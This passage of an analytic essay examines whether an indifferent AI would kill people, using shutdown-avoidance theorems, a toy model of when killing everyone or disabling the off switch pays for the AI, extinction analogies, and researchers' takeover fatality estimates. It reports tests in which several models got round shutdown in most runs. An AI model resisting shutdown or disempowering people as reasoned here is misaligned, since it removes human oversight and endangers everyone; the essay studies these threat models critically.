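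They disagree mostly about robots. Cotra believes manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but that they aren't very useful yet, mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough. She expects the AI to improve, and mentions 2025 Google DeepMind videos of robots coping with small changes in their surroundings. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. A human hand has far better touch and control than a robot's, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor isn't worth buying. Six years ago he saw delivery robots that worked well and expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't.

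Neither of them offers a measurement of how reliably a humanoid robot can repair a power line, so both forecasts rest on judgement. Cotra would like someone to map the whole process of producing AI and count how many people it still needs.

The need for people will probably shrink in stages. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three milestones that could apply to any industry, including AI production.

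| Stage | What happens to output if people are gone |
|---|---|
| Today | It falls to zero |
| Adequacy | It falls steeply, but machines can just barely produce something |
| Parity | It falls less than it would if the AI systems were gone instead |
| Supremacy | It rises |

An AI that killed everyone at adequacy might survive but would lose most of its production, so it would have good reason to wait. At supremacy, people would only slow it down. Cotra compares this to chess, where a human partner no longer improves a computer's play.

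Before then, an AI could lose more from the death of a worker it relies on as it became more capable. Lee expects people and robots to complement each other for a long time, and a worker who keeps a nearly automatic mine running contributes more to the AI's supplies than a worker with a shovel. This counts against the claim that the gap always widens with capability.

### Institutions the AI could do without

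Institutions are useful to the AI only if they help keep it running, as a power company does. Criminal appeals, elections and communities that speak a minority language mostly don't help with that.

An AI depends on only part of what some institutions do. Commercial courts help chip makers enforce contracts, so the AI could lose supplies if those courts closed. But it needs only a predictable way of settling disputes, which an automated tribunal might provide. Even with such a tribunal, people would still have lost the right to argue their case before a judge who answers to the public.

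The AI might even benefit from abolishing elections. Its data centres keep running no matter who wins, and voters may choose a government that restricts AI.

The language community is a purer example of a loss that the AI wouldn't notice. Suppose an AI floods a valley to get cooling water for a data centre. The valley's 3,000 residents, the only speakers of their language, move to several cities, where their children grow up speaking other languages. The AI gains water and loses only the futures in which the community survives. Survivors of a dictatorship can hold elections again, though too late for anyone who died without a vote. But once the valley's last fluent speakers have died, recordings can preserve their words, but nobody can restore the generations that would have grown up speaking the language.

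An AI might have reason to protect an institution it doesn't need if people it does need would stop working over the loss of that institution. Borretti argues in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* that people can in effect veto a political order by withdrawing their labour. If power engineers would walk out over a cancelled election, an AI that needed the engineers would have a reason to leave elections alone. This protects only what the engineers would strike for, and Borretti expects people to lose this leverage once AI works the factories and drives the trucks.

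### Why most goals favour staying switched on

Turner and colleagues provide the best-known formal result on why an AI might avoid being switched off. It uses POWER, their measure of an agent's average ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

Their main example has eight states. The agent starts in one and has three possible moves. One shuts it down permanently. The other two lead through separate entrances to a left-hand room and a right-hand room, and the agent can never leave the room it enters. Each room has an upper and a lower spot. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either spot or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in the lower spot, but if it moves to the upper one, it has to move back down immediately.

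Let the rewards again be independent random draws between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent has only one state left, so its POWER is the average of one draw, ½. In either spot in the right-hand room, it can settle in the better of two states, and the best of two draws averages ⅔. In the lower spot on the left, its POWER is

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{\gamma}{2}\right)$$

where γ is again the discount. At γ = 0.9 this is about 0.59. It is lower than on the right because an agent that prefers the upper spot can be there only every other step.

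Under the theorem, "most" reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, where "most" is again counted over the ways of shuffling a goal's rewards among the states. A goal that gives 1 point in a single state and nothing elsewhere has eight versions, one for each state that could hold the point. For an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run, shutdown is best in one version, the left-hand room in two and the right-hand room in two. In the other three, the point is in the start or an entrance, where the agent can't stay, so all three moves are equally good. Staying switched on is therefore better in four versions and shutdown in one.

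Turner and colleagues prove that, whatever goal you start with, the versions that favour shutdown never outnumber those that favour staying on. Whenever shutdown is best, swapping its reward with the reward for a spot in the right-hand room makes staying on best instead, so each version that favours shutdown has a partner that favours staying on.

The proof doesn't refer to human survival. POWER depends on the agent's state, its discount rate and its possible rewards, and shutdown is a state that the agent can't leave. Suppose the operators live if the agent enters the left-hand room and die if it enters the right-hand one. None of the numbers change, and most goals still favour the right-hand room. Most goals would also favour that room if the operators survived only there.

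Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER leads an agent to disempower anyone else.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorem can't support the conclusion that AI will probably disempower humanity. That conclusion needs what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many kinds of intelligent agent would probably pursue certain things, such as power, so far that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. This is much stronger than saying that power is useful. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness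 and other people's welfare.

Thorstad objects that the theorem supports the wrong step in the argument. If an AI is already pursuing something catastrophic, its resistance to shutdown helps explain why people can't easily stop it, but not why it was pursuing that outcome. A preference for keeping options open doesn't settle that question either. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could close off options by leaving the AI with fewer agents to interact with.

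*If Anyone Builds It* has the best available answer to this. It argues that an AI with lasting goals would want to be permanently free of human interference, because anyone who can cut its power may do so later. It would therefore prefer to control its own infrastructure and leave other agents few decisions that matter. This supplies the step the theorem lacks, provided that the AI is indifferent to people and can take control at an acceptable risk. But it gives the AI a reason to remove people's ability to cut its power, which needn't involve killing them.

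In his next objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state in the diagram with Dreamland, a large network of states that the AI can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there, and designers could make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. A defender could reply that a sophisticated AI would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what an AI will do, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

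Dreamland shows that counting states is unreliable, but an AI can have a reason to avoid shutdown that doesn't depend on counting them. An AI that wants to build telescopes can't do so in Dreamland or while switched off, so it will avoid both. Elliott Thornley made this precise in a theorem he proved in 2024. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it.

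Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that a request to shut down can change what an agent prefers. The request is evidence that carrying on could end badly, and an agent that respects people has a further reason to comply. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when asked. He grants that an agent with little concern for human wishes would also care little about disobeying them, but thinks anyone who expects such agents still has to argue for that assumption.

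Thorstad's last objection is to the shuffling of rewards. He describes an agent whose goal gives a reward of 3 for being shut down, 2 in each spot in the left-hand room, 1 in each spot in the right-hand room and 0 elsewhere. This agent prefers to be shut down, but if you shuffle its rewards in every possible way, shutdown is the single best long-run outcome in only about 19% of cases. The agent acts on the goal it has, and the shuffled versions matter only if training could easily have produced them. For comparison, Thorstad could have had different parents, but he doesn't think he could easily have come to prefer robbing an old lady to helping her across the street.

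In 2023, Krakovna and Kramár tried to connect the counting to training. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training, whatever rewards that function assigns to unfamiliar states. Thorstad rightly objects that this is too strong, since a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino one. Turner and Tadepalli's result about redirecting an agent by changing a few parameters avoids this assumption, but doesn't show how often real training would redirect an agent towards harm.

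Tests on existing models don't fill this gap. In one that Thorstad examines, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. When the user told them to comply, the rates fell to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. These results show that some models will protect a task from interruption unless they have clear instructions, but nothing in the test could hurt anyone, so it doesn't show what a model would do if the task were killing people.

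Thorstad's criticisms give good reason not to read the theorem as a forecast of how likely an AI is to turn on people. But several of his replies assume the AI cares at least a little about what people want, so they are less reassuring about an AI that is indifferent.

### As the AI's need for people falls

The need for people and the threat of shutdown give an AI opposing incentives, as an invented example shows. An indifferent AI values each year of operation at 1 and discounts the future by a factor of 0.99 a year. While people are alive, they keep it running, but each year there is a 2% chance that they shut it down for good. Suppose it could kill everyone without fail. Nobody could then switch it off, but it would have only a probability *p* of being able to maintain itself, and would otherwise stop at once.

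Leaving people alone permanently is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.98) to this AI, or about 34. Killing everyone now is worth 100*p*, which is far worse for the AI while *p* is close to zero but would be better if *p* were fixed above about 0.34.

But *p* may be rising, and the AI can wait. If *p*′ is next year's probability, waiting a year and then killing everyone is worth 1 + 97.02*p*′. At *p* = 0.5, waiting is better if *p*′ will be above about 0.505. Above *p* = 0.98, no possible increase in *p* is worth another year's risk of shutdown, so the AI kills everyone immediately. Its need for people therefore delays the killing but gives it no lasting reason to spare them.

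This result depends on the threat of shutdown. If people couldn't shut the AI down, leaving them alone would be worth 100, and killing them could never be worth more. However, the example ignores the land and energy that people use. An AI that wanted those could have a reason to kill people who posed no threat to it.

The AI could also disable the switch and keep the workers. In the example, this removes the 2% risk without requiring the AI to maintain itself, so it is better for the AI than killing everyone whenever *p* is below 1. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take robust control of the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Lee describes how this might work, with an AI making the major decisions and directing people who wear cameras and earpieces. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Even if an AI strongly needs workers, then, that need protects their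 lives much better than it protects their courts or elections.

The protection also weakens before AI systems stop needing people entirely. Cotra worries that once they need only hundreds or thousands of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could sustain a takeover. The AI would then have no practical need for anyone else.

Turner and colleagues also prove a limit on how much POWER an AI can lose by destroying something it can rebuild. If an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, its POWER in the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. Suppose a model records only whether the power grid works, and the AI can wreck or rebuild it in one step. At γ = 0.99, wrecking the grid lowers the AI's POWER by at most 0.01, even if the repair crews die in the process.

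Cotra points out that an AI capable of running its whole supply chain might still depend on people because nobody had given it the robots to do so. Keeping people in charge of power stations and repairs could therefore prolong the protection. But she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready. She forecasts that AI will probably stop needing people within ten years, while Lee's median forecast is fifty years.

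## Extinct species and attempts to bring them back

Humans already have roughly the same relationship to most other species that a self-sufficient AI would have to people. They can wipe out a species, rarely depend on any single one, and are learning to build substitutes.

### A virus that few people mourn

Smallpox killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. Vaccination teams coordinated by the World Health Organization eliminated the virus from one country after another until the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977. The virus no longer exists in nature, but laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold stocks.

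People gained options from this extinction. Health services stopped vaccinating every child against smallpox and could spend the money on something else, and people whom the virus would have killed or blinded could live their lives. Like the door-keeper, the virus had greatly limited what people could do. An agent that cared only about its own options would have got rid of the virus.

Few people regret the virus's extinction. It was as distinctive as the species whose loss Sunstein had in mind, but nothing about it made it worth keeping, so irreversibility alone doesn't make a loss bad.

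An agent that judges an extinction by its effect on the agent's own options would rightly favor eradicating smallpox, but it would also favor eradicating any population that restricted it as severely. An AI that expects people to switch it off could reason about them the way people reasoned about the virus.

### What the passenger pigeon took with it

The passenger pigeon was probably the most numerous bird in North America in the early nineteenth century, numbering perhaps three to five billion. Commercial hunters used the telegraph and the railways to find the flocks and sell the meat, while settlers cleared the forests where the birds nested. Almost no wild birds remained by 1900, and the last captive one, Martha, died at Cincinnati Zoo in 1914.

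Americans in 1914 could do far more than their grandparents, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the passenger pigeon. The fair comparison is with a 1914 in which the pigeons had survived, and even then it is hard to name much that people could no longer do. They had other meat to eat, and farmers no longer lost grain to the flocks.

The best reply for option preservation is that the hunters didn't know what they were destroying. Westeren (2025), in *Preserving value in the face of climate change*, notes that a species often has several roles in its ecosystem, such as feeding one species and keeping another in check, and that people may not have noticed all of them. The ecologist David Blockstein suggested a possible example in 1998. Passenger pigeons ate huge numbers of acorns and beechnuts. Without the pigeons, more nuts may be left for mice, which carry the bacterium that causes Lyme disease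 and pass it to ticks. If he is right, the hunters helped to spread a disease that doctors didn't identify until the 1970s. His idea is hard to test because nobody can bring back the flocks and measure their effect on the number of ticks.

This reply gives a long-lived agent a reason for caution. A hunter who discounts the future by 5% a year values a benefit that arrives in 100 years at less than 1% of its size. An AI with the discount factor of 0.99 a year used in the shutdown example values it at 37%. Keeping a small sample may not be enough. The captive flocks of passenger pigeons died out, possibly because the birds bred well only in huge colonies, so an agent that doesn't know how many it needs has a reason to keep a large population.

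However, the reply has a limit that better foresight wouldn't remove. Westeren argues that another species could often take over a lost one's role, though finding and introducing one may be difficult and expensive. A more capable agent could do this more cheaply, so it would have less to fear from surprises. The harm Blockstein identified, if he is right, fell on people with Lyme disease, and the calculation omits the billions of birds that hunters shot.

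### Colossal's "dire wolf"

The dire wolf was a large predator that died out in the Americas about 12,000 years ago. On 7 April 2025, the Texas company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought the species back. It had produced three pups, two of which, Romulus and Remus, were about six months old.

Colossal's scientists recovered dire wolf DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old skull, according to Scientific American. They took cells from a living grey wolf, edited a handful of genes to imitate dire wolf traits, and made clones from the edited cells. Beth Shapiro, the company's chief scientist, described the results as "grey wolves with 20 edits" in an interview quoted in Boing Boing's *Colossal exaggeration* (2025). Colossal estimates that the two species share 99.5% of their DNA. A wolf's genome has about 2.4 billion letters, so they differ at about 12 million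 of them. Many of those differences probably have no visible effect, but 20 edits is a very small share of the total.

The company's case depends on how a species is defined. Shapiro has used a definition based on appearance, whereas most scientists ask whether animals can produce fertile offspring together, as Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'* explains. Neither test works well here, because nobody has seen a living dire wolf to compare with the pups, and there is none for them to breed with.

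Independent specialists mostly rejected the claim. The IUCN Canid Specialist Group's *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) stated that the animals are neither dire wolves nor adequate proxies (stand-ins for an extinct species that serve a conservation purpose). The group, which advises the International Union for Conservation of Nature, found no evidence that the pups' traits differed from those of grey wolves or resembled those of dire wolves. It added that the mammoths and giant ground sloths that dire wolves hunted are also extinct, and that grey wolves now fill the dire wolves' place in the ecosystem.

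Colossal says its project fully follows the IUCN's principles for creating proxies. Philip Seddon, a zoologist who chaired the working group behind those principles, disagrees. He told the Science Media Centre that the pups are genetically modified wolves and that "for now extinction really is forever". In The Wildlife Society's *Are dire wolves back and what would that mean*, the wolf researcher Joey Hinton said that only the company was calling them dire wolves. But the US Department of the Interior had welcomed "the revival of the dire wolf" in a statement that Colossal displays on its website.

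The specialists have the stronger argument. Shapiro told New Scientist that nobody can bring back an animal identical to an extinct species, and she said that the company had been open about this from the start. The remaining question is how close a substitute has to be. In the replacement-time calculation, a modeller answered it by setting the distance between the original door-keeper and the new one. Here, the company that made the replacement chose a standard that 20 edits might meet.

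The IUCN Canid Specialist Group worries that talk of reversing extinction will make people feel less urgency about protecting the species that remain. It hasn't measured this effect, but its reasoning matches the calculation, in which a shorter replacement time lowered the penalty for killing. A false belief that replacement is easy would lower an agent's caution just as much as a true one. The group also accepts that gene editing could help living species, for example by removing harmful mutations from small, inbred populations.

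### Origins, particular things and qualities

Philosophers disagree about whether Colossal would undo the loss of the dire wolf if it eventually produced an animal that no specialist could tell from one.

*Faking Nature* begins with a company that wants to mine coastal dunes and promises to rebuild them afterwards. Elliot rejects what he calls the restoration thesis, the claim that rebuilding would fully make up for the destruction. He grants that the company could restore the dunes so well that a close inspection would find no difference, but argues that people value a wild place partly for how it came to exist. Similarly, someone who expects a Vermeer for his birthday and receives a perfect replica has good reason to be disappointed. If a thief secretly swaps a real Vermeer for a replica, the owner has lost something even if he never finds out.

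Elliot argues that some of nature's value depends on an unbroken history, which no engineer can supply afterwards. He doesn't claim that restored nature is worthless, or that its lower value settles whether to mine. A replanted forest with living animals is still far better than a plastic one.

Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, rejects the comparison with art forgery and argues for treating malicious restoration separately from other kinds. That seems right, because a mining company that offers restoration to get permission to destroy is in a different position from volunteers who replant a forest somebody else burned. Westeren raises the more basic problem that somebody still has to explain why a natural history is valuable. Humans are part of nature, so the line between natural and artificial is hard to draw, and many man-made things have unique histories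 too.

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. The bias can rest on a thing's special relation to a person, as with a family heirloom, or on its value as the particular thing it is. *Question of conservatism* (2008), a post on a philosophy blog, quotes his argument that you can value a painting until something better comes along, but you can't cherish it on those terms. If you would happily swap a Tintoretto for a slightly better Picasso, you value only the beauty in the Tintoretto, not the painting itself.

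Cohen's bias has limits, because a large enough improvement can justify a replacement. Bader (2013), reviewing Cohen's book *Finding Oneself in the Other*, puts this as a condition. If *x* exists and *y* could replace it, the replacement is justified only when

$$V(y) - V(x) > \Delta(x)$$

where *V* is the value a thing has apart from the bias and Δ(*x*) is the extra weight that *x* gets for existing. Suppose a statue is worth 10, the extra weight is always 3, and a sculptor could recarve the stone into a statue worth 12 or one worth 14. Only the statue worth 14 justifies destroying the original. But if the sculptor wrongly carves the one worth 12, it now exists and gets its own extra weight. Replacing it with the statue worth 14 would gain only 2, so the sculptor should leave it alone. His mistake has become something to protect.

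Bader also points out that the replacement will get the extra weight as soon as it exists, so counting that weight in advance would cancel the bias. If a designer tries to protect people by giving an AI a bonus for each person who exists, the AI could expect the same bonus for anyone it made as a replacement, unless the designer rules that out. Bader suggests that existing things might instead have a status that others must respect, which extra value can't capture.

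Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, thinks it is a mistake to treat the value of people's lives like mass, where swapping one 3-gram object for another leaves the total unchanged. On his view, we have reason to preserve something worth caring about for its own sake when continuing to exist is good for it. Many philosophers also hold that coming into existence can't be better for someone than never existing. If they are right, creating a new person gives that person no benefit that could balance the loss to the person who died. Nebel says that things can go well or badly for the Nazi Party, but that nobody has reason to care about it for its own sake. The same is true of the smallpox virus, so the view also explains why its eradication was no loss.

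On the opposing view, only a thing's qualities matter, so anything with the same qualities is a full replacement. Westeren quotes the economist Robert Solow, who wrote that a sustainable economy need not conserve any single thing as long as it replaces what it uses with something that serves later generations equally well. *Question of conservatism* points out that a utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they produce, can still object to destroying a Tintoretto because it harms an owner who loves it. Cohen and the utilitarian disagree mainly about valuable things that nobody is attached to. The post calls Cohen's argument the best objection to utilitarianism its author had met, but concludes that attachment to particular things is a happy mistake.

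Commenters on the post are less impressed by Cohen. One suspects status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever already exists. Another imagines repeatedly replacing our loved ones with better ones until the world is close to utopia, and finds it absurd to call this a long series of terrible acts. The first criticism is fair when applied to a painting. The second is much weaker, because it describes how good the world is at the end and leaves out everyone removed along the way.

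The two sides can also come closer to agreeing. Sass observes in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* that someone who judges acts by their results can count a thing's historical significance among its valuable properties, which would make a replica less valuable than the original. But an agent would do this only if it already cared about the thing's history.

### A person, a species and a way of life

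Suppose an AI kills a woman and then makes a duplicate with her memories and character. If only qualities matter, the world is as good as before, except that her wish to go on living and her family's wish to have her back are unmet, and a happier duplicate could outweigh both. Elliot's reasoning implies that the duplicate is worth less to the family because it has the wrong origin. That is true, but it treats her death as a loss to other people, like the theft of a Vermeer. Cohen's view is better, because she mattered as the particular person she was. Nebel's account best explains why her death is a loss to her. The duplicate's years are good for the duplicate, and she gets none of them. This holds unless the duplicate is the same person, a possibility that stored human minds raise more directly.

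The view that only qualities matter is much more plausible for a species. If engineers released birds that looked and behaved like passenger pigeons and again flew in flocks large enough to darken the sky, Elliot could say that these flocks had no continuous history with the old ones, and Cohen could say that the original species was still gone. Yet much of what people miss about the pigeons would have returned. Westeren argues that most species are irreplaceable only in practice, because no adequate substitute is available yet. The exceptions are species with which a community has built an important relationship.

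If that is right, better technology could repair part of the moral loss as well as the agent's own loss, and the gap would narrow for species but not for individual birds. Westeren thinks individual humans and at least some animals are irreplaceable in their own right, and a new flock would not benefit a pigeon that a hunter shot in 1870.

A community's way of life lies somewhere between a person and a species. Westeren explains how it can be irreplaceable even if people value it only for its properties. One of those properties is the relationship a practice develops over generations with the people who keep it going, which a new replacement can't have. In American coal towns, for example, many residents value mining because their families have done it for generations, so money can't fully compensate them for losing it. Westeren also accepts that climate policy probably has to end coal mining,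 because even an irreplaceable practice can do too much harm to keep.

In the valley that an AI flooded for cooling water, whether the loss can be repaired depends on who restores the community and when. If the 3,000 residents could return within a few years, they could resume most of their old life themselves, and on all three views much of the loss would be repaired. Suppose instead that the last speakers have died and an AI teaches their language to children from recordings. If only qualities matter, the loss is repaired once the children speak the language as well as the valley's people did. On Elliot's and Cohen's views it isn't, because the chain of speakers has broken and the original community is gone. The children might come to love the language as much as the valley's people did, which would be good for them, but the people who were scattered would still have spent the rest of their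 lives without their community.

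## Human extinction by an AI that keeps copies or records of people

Option preservation should protect people best against human extinction. An indifferent AI can lose a surveyor or a language community and keep most of what humanity might offer it, because billions of other people are still alive. If everyone dies, it loses every memory that nobody wrote down, every idea people would have had later, and anyone it might have bargained with. Even an AI that no longer needs human workers could decide that wiping out the species is too final. But it could also scan or freeze people, keep the records, and let the people die.

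### What people might be good for

*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* argues that an AI would keep people as a source of information. On this account, an AI learns by finding patterns in data, so to become more capable it needs data with patterns it hasn't yet found. Human civilisation is the richest known source of such data, since stars and gas planets are simple. An AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips might one day meet a rival whose goal is to turn it into screwdrivers, and something the first AI had learned from human life might help it win. It would therefore interfere with people as little as possible, to avoid spoiling the data.

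The essay compares humanity to the silver mine at Potosí. The comparison is unfortunate, because Spain worked that mine with forced labour. A commenter raises a similar worry, that a free and happy human society is unlikely to be the arrangement of matter that produces the most surprises. The AI might learn more from people in servitude, or from a species it had designed. One reply in the comments is that interference would contaminate the data, as when a language model trains on the output of an older one. That is a reason to leave some people undisturbed, but scientists usually learn more from experiments than from observation, and an AI could do both.

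People might also be useful in trade with other powers. Chakrabarti suggests that aliens might judge whether an AI is trustworthy by how it treated humanity. According to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Rolf Nelson proposed a stranger version, involving simulations, on a message board in 2007, and it later appeared in the book *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture". Humans somewhere else who keep control of their own AI could simulate AIs that believe they have just defeated humanity, and reward the ones that spare people. An AI that really has defeated humanity can't be sure it isn't in one of these simulations. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, thinks people would give up much more than a billionth of a universe to survive, so they could provide the reward.

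Turchin, who wrote the open letter about regret, treats people mainly as a hedge against the AI's ignorance. In an online exchange, he guesses that a young AI should see at least a 10% chance that it is in a simulation and about a 10% chance that it will meet aliens. He gives a 10% chance in each case that having preserved humans will make a difference. Adding the two resulting 1% chances, he concludes that preserving humans removes a 2% risk to the AI's survival.

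If sparing people takes a billionth of everything the AI will ever own, that 2% is worth 20 million times what the AI gives up. Turchin's guesses could therefore be far too high and still favour sparing people. But sparing people could also lower the AI's chances of survival, because nobody knows what simulators or aliens want. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, objects that somebody would have to give up resources for humans in particular when there are countless other things to care about. However, a few interested parties giving up a small amount would be enough, and it is hard to see why many would give up anything to have a powerless species killed. This is the best argument that an indifferent AI would spare people, because it relies on a threat to the AI's own survival and does not require people to be the best available use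 of their matter.

### Why an indifferent AI might kill them anyway

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues against the hope that an AI with no interest in people would leave them alone. Living things contain energy, and an AI that used it could spread faster and reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe puts them out of range. Soares recalls, without having checked, that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, and the AI could take both. It could also kill everyone indirectly by building a Dyson sphere, a structure around the sun that captures its light, and leaving Earth to freeze.

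Soares adds the familiar worry that people might build a second superintelligence, and thinks killing them would be easier than guarding against this. A commenter disputes this, arguing that even several AI guards for each person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive.

Soares also explains why people's usefulness might not last. The number of horses fell sharply after people invented the car, and the horses that remain are there because some people like them. Farmers keep cows because nobody can yet turn the matter in a cow into something more useful. By the same logic, an AI would stop trading with people once it could make better trading partners out of their atoms.

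In a comment on the post, Christiano said that Soares should give quantities. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, because keeping Earth habitable would delay its expansion by something like a month. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference about people, in either direction, would outweigh the resources. Soares replied that his post concerns only an AI with no such preference. He is right about that narrow case, because an AI that gets nothing from people's survival has no reason to give up even a trillionth of its resources for it.

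### Keeping the records instead

An AI that sees some use in people need not keep them alive to preserve that use. A commenter in the exchange with Turchin argues that an AI running on the whole output of a star would lose little by wiping out humanity if it kept a few yottabytes of genomes and maps of brain connections in cold storage. Likewise, a person who cleans a kitchen loses nothing by killing the bacteria if anything they could offer can be rediscovered later.

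Soares accepts that an AI might save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. He still counts this as killing everyone, since people's survival would then depend on the buyers' competence and compassion. Chakrabarti comes close to allowing for the same possibility in his letter, where he asks an AI determined to eliminate humanity's ecosystem to at least make sure that it can restore Earth afterwards.

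How well records substitute for living people depends on what an AI wants them for. An AI that wants to know how an intelligent species evolved could learn much from genomes, fossils and libraries. An AI that wants something to trade, however, needs records that the buyer will accept. Chakrabarti points out that aliens may have picked up decades of radio signals from Earth, or may be watching it now, so they might be able to tell a surviving civilisation from a recently rebuilt one. Turchin wants people to announce that if they ever simulate hostile AIs, they will not treat one that merely freezes everyone as friendly. An AI that believed this announcement would gain nothing in that trade by keeping frozen bodies.

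The announcement takes little effort and may be worth making. But it helps only if the AI thinks people will one day be able to do what they announced, and only if they care enough about the difference between frozen and living people to give something up for it.

### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, the expected share of people killed would be about 50% and the chance of human extinction about 25%. He also gives separate estimates for three causes of death. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the figures are personal judgements.

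| Cause | Greenblatt's guess about deaths | His guess about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion that makes Earth uninhabitable | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The total of roughly 50% comes from adding the 25% chance that everyone dies to the deaths in the other 75% of cases, where he expects about 35% of people to die.

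Greenblatt agrees with Soares that industrial expansion would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to prevent it, but he is more hopeful because a very small motive could be enough. He thinks sheltering people would delay expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month, so a patient AI would lose less than a billionth of its eventual resources. He gives an 85% chance that AIs will have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care slightly or because they expect somebody else to compensate them. He also gives a 20% chance that such a motive will fail to save people, which leaves about a 70% chance that it saves them. He attributes maybe 60% of his hope for a small motive to trade and the other 40% to AIs that care a little.

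A small motive protects people much less during the takeover itself. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people, because they would find it harder to win or keep power otherwise. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* likewise ranks the AI's survival above its interest in human data.

People readily revise these estimates. One commenter under Soares's post first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, lowered it to about a third after thinking a little longer, and later settled on about 20%. Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements about the figures should change what anyone does, since people would lose control of the future either way.

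Greenblatt's figures also depend on what counts as death. He counts people as dead if an AI digitises their brains without their consent and they would object on reflection, but not if they consented or would have been fine with it. By his definition, an AI that kills everyone and keeps their brain scans has caused extinction, unless the people would accept the result.

### A shelter or a scan

Under Greenblatt's post, a commenter objected that this small motive might lead the AI to store people rather than keep them alive. Greenblatt had said that storing people as digital minds might take a trillionth of the AI's resources, compared with probably well under a billionth for keeping their bodies alive. In the discussion, he estimated the difference at anywhere from nothing to a factor of a thousand. This surprised the commenter, who was comparing the resources needed to feed and house people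 for generations with those needed to keep them in storage and restart them if a buyer appeared.

Greenblatt replied that upkeep hardly matters, because an AI that controls many galaxies could give people a whole star for less than $10^{-20}$ of what it has. The delay at the start matters more, because every month of waiting puts some distant galaxies out of reach. Whether the AI shelters people or scans them, it has to round them up and build the shelters or scanners, so he thinks the two delays would be similar.

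The commenter then asked whether the AI would have to start its expansion from the Moon and Mercury to avoid wrecking Earth, which might be much slower. Greenblatt suggested that it could industrialise Earth at full speed until it could build the shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then continue. He thought leaving Earth itself intact would take longer, but probably less than a year. The commenter largely accepted that the delay was the main drawback, but added that even a tiny fraction of the reachable galaxies is many galaxies.

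Greenblatt is probably right about upkeep. His comparison of the delays is weaker because it assumes the AI would scan everyone. An AI that wants information or a bargaining chip could scan only 10,000 people. If a scanner took a day per brain (an invented figure), recording eight billion people in a year would require 22 million scanners, while recording the sample would require 28. Sheltering 10,000 people would also take few resources. Either way, the AI would keep most of the option despite losing nearly all the people.

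Chakrabarti argues against keeping only a sample of people. Among billions of people, a few may produce ideas unlike anyone else's, and the rest sustain the civilisation that makes those ideas possible. If one person in ten million is like that, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 0.1% chance of including one. An AI could improve its chances by choosing people whose work it had read, but it couldn't choose those who were still children or not yet born.

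They also disagreed about consent. The commenter described an AI that lets people choose between dying, living in a bare shelter and becoming digital minds with far better lives. Most might choose to become digital, but the commenter called this ambiguous consent at best, and thought that most people today would see becoming digital as closer to death than to survival. Greenblatt answered that not digitising people who consider it death is a fairly natural form of kindness, and that it takes few extra resources. An AI that kept people only to preserve its own options would lack this kindness, so it would use whichever form of storage took fewer resources.

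### What a scan would have to capture

Nobody has yet read a memory from a preserved brain. In a survey, neuroscientists gave a median estimate of 40% for the chance that a well-preserved brain would retain a person's long-term memories. Doctors typically gave a 25% chance that anyone could ever revive a patient preserved in this way. These are opinions about medicine, but an AI that kept frozen bodies would also be relying on memories surviving preservation and on revival being possible.

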